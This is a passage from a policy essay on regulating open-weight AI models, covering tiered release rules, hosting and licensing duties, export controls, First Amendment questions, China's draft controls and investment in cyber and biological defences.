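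Özcan and colleagues would turn these separate decisions into a system of tiers, in which risk assessments determine how openly a developer may release a model. Before publishing an advanced model's weights, a developer would need credible evidence that it could manage the risks, though most small models would pass the assessments easily.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes some of the most specific proposals of this kind, made by Chinese legal scholars. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls. Developers would in principle not publish core technology relevant to national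 security, or would share it only within a controlled group. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of prohibited releases, covering any model whose weights could help someone synthesise biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

Read literally, Huang's rule would prohibit nearly every good programming model, since all of them can find some software flaws. A workable rule would need to specify how much help is too much, and compared with what. Setting that limit is the weak point of every tiered system. A fixed limit will soon forbid models that add nothing to what people can already download, but if the limit moves with the best public model, each release raises it for the next. Regulators could use marginal risk for ordinary decisions and set a few absolute limits, such as on reliable help with a biological weapon.

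A model can also become too capable for its tier when people find better ways to use it, and regulators cannot move it to a more restrictive tier once it has been published.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and licences

Most people download a published model from a site such as Hugging Face or use it through a cloud company. A law could require sharing sites to remove models altered for criminal use, record which models each upload is based on, and check users' identities before letting them download the most dangerous files. It could also require cloud companies to monitor the open models they run for customers, as developers monitor closed ones.

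Such duties would do most against harms that depend on models being easy to obtain. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many offenders would struggle to build such a model themselves, so removing ready-made ones from popular sites would probably prevent some abuse. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that ending downloads can slow a model's spread but not reverse it. It suggests that developers also publish a safer replacement to hasten the old model's decline in use.

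Determined people will get around these controls by moving to a site in another country or sharing files directly, but most of them couldn't use a model as large as Kimi K3 without a hosting company. A more serious objection is that a site with millions of models can't examine each one. If it were liable for every harmful model, it would probably delete anything doubtful, including safety researchers' work. Requiring sites to act promptly on specific complaints would avoid much of this.

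Developers can prohibit certain uses of a model in its licence without any new law. But Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. Licences work better against businesses that can be located and have a reputation to protect. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), Alibaba and Moonshot have used their licences to seek a share of the revenue of companies that host their models. A developer could use the same contracts to require hosts to keep filters switched on.

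### Why export controls miss published weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of advanced closed models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, which the government would probably have granted for certain allies and refused elsewhere. The rule did not cover the weights of published models, because American export regulations do not apply to published software and technology. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer, but could have published them without one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply, and Cheung and Wang found no replacement as of August 2026.

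Congress could remove the exemption for published software, but the controls still wouldn't work on files already abroad. To control new models, Congress would have to treat posting weights online as an export to every country. An article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access. It adds that export controls do little about misuse at home, since a criminal in the United States can use a model without exporting anything.

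Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, where the government can find a company that controls something others need. Such companies include those that hold unpublished weights, make advanced chips, or rent them out. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power. This kind of control can slow the training of the next open-weight model and make it harder to run many copies of an existing one, but it can't take a model away from someone who has the weights and a few chips.

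### What a ban would require

A government that wanted to ban dangerous open-weight models would first have to define them. A compute threshold would miss distilled models and gradually go out of date, while a capability threshold would require testing every candidate. By July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, the discussion in Washington had turned to banning models by country of origin, or at least labelling them. Origin could also be hard to establish, because Alibaba's Qwen models have a vast number of derivatives, including one of the models built by Singapore's national AI programme. Lawmakers would need to decide whether a copy of Qwen fine-tuned by an American company still counted as Chinese.

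A government restricting open-weight models would have to choose whether to ban publishing, hosting or possessing them. A ban on publishing would apply to a few dozen developers and would be fairly easy to enforce domestically. Banning hosting as well would affect sharing sites and cloud companies. A ban on possession would extend to universities, businesses and hobbyists, and could only be enforced by searching private computers for files that are easy to hide. Each extension would bring less benefit, because the people most likely to obey are the least dangerous.

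A ban on publishing a model has little chance of keeping an ability scarce unless it applies before the model is released and no equivalent is already public. The regulator would need to learn about such models early, test them well and have the power to order a developer to delay release.

Few people in this debate want a general ban on open-weight models. Critics accused Anthropic of supporting one, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly denied. According to *Responsibility follows control*, a post by an open-source advocate, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy similarly called a ban "a terrible idea" but argued that open models should still be subject to duties to reduce risk. *Responsibility follows control* warns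 that restrictions might mainly concentrate power in the largest AI companies. Anthropic sells closed models and would face less competition under strict rules, so regulators should judge its proposal by what the tests would require and who would run them.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

In the United States, a ban or licensing system would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals panel ruled for him, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. According to Lawfare, the opinion has no legal force but has influenced other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that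 the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights are a harder case than source code, which a programmer can read to learn how to encrypt a message. Nobody can learn the information stored in Kimi K3 by reading its 2.8 trillion numbers. On this view, weights are more like a machine than a book. But researchers do study weights to understand how models work, and a court might find that publishing them communicates something to those experts.

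Even if weights are speech, the government may still be able to regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Similar reasoning could support a rule about models that can carry out cyberattacks, but not one about models that express Chinese political views.

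TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that if AI output has no protection, the government could dictate what models may and must say. This warning is about output and does not settle whether weights are protected, but officials who could license weights might refuse a model because they disliked its answers.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. These might resemble the rules the Supreme Court set in older film censorship cases, which required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and allow prompt review by a judge. Under similar rules for AI, an agency might have 30 days to show that a model met a published definition of danger, after which the developer could publish the model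 unless a court agreed to a longer delay. Such protections would be worth having even if courts never required them, given how the government used a confidential letter against Anthropic in June 2026.

### China's position

Most of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers, whom American restrictions would not cover. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and openness, but said they must also "ensure security and controllability" and guard against loss of control. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension rather than a promise to keep publishing models whatever the risk.

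Publishing model weights has served China well so far. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals, and that open weights let developers everywhere improve the models and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data without depending on a foreign supplier. Chinese companies also gain customers who might not trust a Chinese online service. A product director at Z.ai said Americans "just don't accept your API", the interface through which customers use a hosted model.

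Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. A cyberattack on Chinese systems, or proof that a model could help create a pathogen, seems more likely to change it. Officials may also believe they can safely wait. American companies are ahead, so a new danger should appear in the United States first and give China time to stop the next release. This plan works only if American companies disclose the danger, but some of the most important evidence about their models is secret.

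An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few actors other than the United States have the equipment to use them on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States has better models. The engineer underestimates criminals, who can rent two dozen chips or use a careless hosting provider.

Signs of restriction appeared before Xi's speech. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including a bar on public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models.

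AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

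Companies had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, although the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 22 October an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later. This early evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to know about releases in advance and be able to refuse one, but not to stop them all. Registration gives it early notice that the US government lacks for most American models.

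Like the American rule of 2025, the Chinese draft does not apply to technology that is already public, so both governments could intervene only before publication.

### Restricting Chinese models or supporting American ones

According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, American officials were discussing responses to Chinese open models in July 2026 that included trade blocklists, security warnings and an executive order on open models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) also describes talk of sanctions and of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

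Supporters of such measures worry about dependence on Chinese models as well as misuse. Sharma compares China's free models to the equipment that Huawei sold to telephone networks around the world. China gives away the weights, sells the products and services around them, and gains from the dependence that follows. A Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote makes a similar point approvingly, arguing that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. Restricting what American companies and agencies use could help reduce dependence, but it would do almost nothing about misuse, because hackers would ignore a trade blocklist and download the models anyway.

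The restrictions would also burden companies that use Chinese open-weight models. These companies would have to pay for a closed model or switch to an open one that suited them less well. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that Chinese open-weight models are increasingly popular around the world, including in the United States.

Others want the government to help American developers compete. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that America's leadership in AI will depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than a single frontier model. Another article in Just Security warns that ending American work on open models would not slow China and would send universities, start-ups and foreign governments to Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also favoured American open models and promised researchers and start-ups better access to computing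 power. The administration's reported exemption of open models from the review of frontier models goes further, because it removes a safety check as well as a burden.

A safe harbour would be a better way to protect careful developers. Developers may worry about being sued years after releasing a model because a stranger altered it and used it to do harm. The law could protect them from such claims if they had taken specified steps before release, such as filtering dangerous material from the training data, letting outsiders test altered versions and publishing the results. Small developers would then know what the law expected. However, a company could follow an outdated list and publish a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous. To reduce this risk, an agency could update the list every year, and the law could deny protection to anyone who ignored bad test results. The EU's AI Act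 offers a different kind of partial protection by exempting open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

Governments could attach similar conditions to public money. A government that pays for a developer's computing power can ask for a full-access audit in return, though it could not easily demand one from a company in Beijing.

### What one country's restraint achieves

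A developer that withholds a model delays public access to its abilities only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Withholding Amazon's Ergo would have caused no delay, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and more capable. Raschka estimated that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models and Kimi about three. On that estimate, the public would have been about three months further behind if every Chinese developer had withheld its recent models and no third country had anything better than Ergo.

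Delaying a model's release by three more months could decide whether a hospital network finishes its repairs in time. But the delay would mostly disadvantage China, which has little reason to accept it while American companies remain free to publish. Both countries would have to hold back models above an agreed level of danger for neither to lose ground to the other.

AsiaOne reports that the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI in September 2026. They could use it to exchange test methods and warnings without agreeing to limit anything. An agreement to withhold certain weights would have one advantage over most arms control, because everyone could see within hours if the weights were published in breach of it. It would not have this advantage if a government secretly passed the weights to an ally.

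### Defences that assume models will spread

Governments could also assume that dangerous abilities will spread and work to limit the harm they cause. Against hacking, governments could use the best available models to find software flaws, pay the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, and help hospitals and water companies install fixes within days. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for unusual outbreaks, and prepare to make vaccines quickly.

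Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that do not achieve their aims. Özcan and colleagues also want investment in public and institutional readiness, but alongside controls on release.

Defence has an advantage over every control on weights because it doesn't depend on where the attacker's model came from. Repairing a flaw stops attacks that rely on it, whether they come from an open-weight model, a stolen model, a badly protected closed model or a human expert. Defence is also useful even if the predicted danger never arrives, and it doesn't require an agreement with China.

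The argument against relying on defence alone is that an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, while a defender with 10,000 has to repair them all. Many small organisations have nobody to do this. The people who profit from AI models also rarely pay for the repairs, so much of the work may not happen without public money or a levy on developers. Faster repairs also do not help the victims of fake sexual images.

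Spending on defence also changes which models are safe to publish, because a model that exploits software flaws is less dangerous when users get fixes quickly. Governments that want the benefits of open models could therefore pay for faster fixes first and let developers publish more capable models as defences improve.
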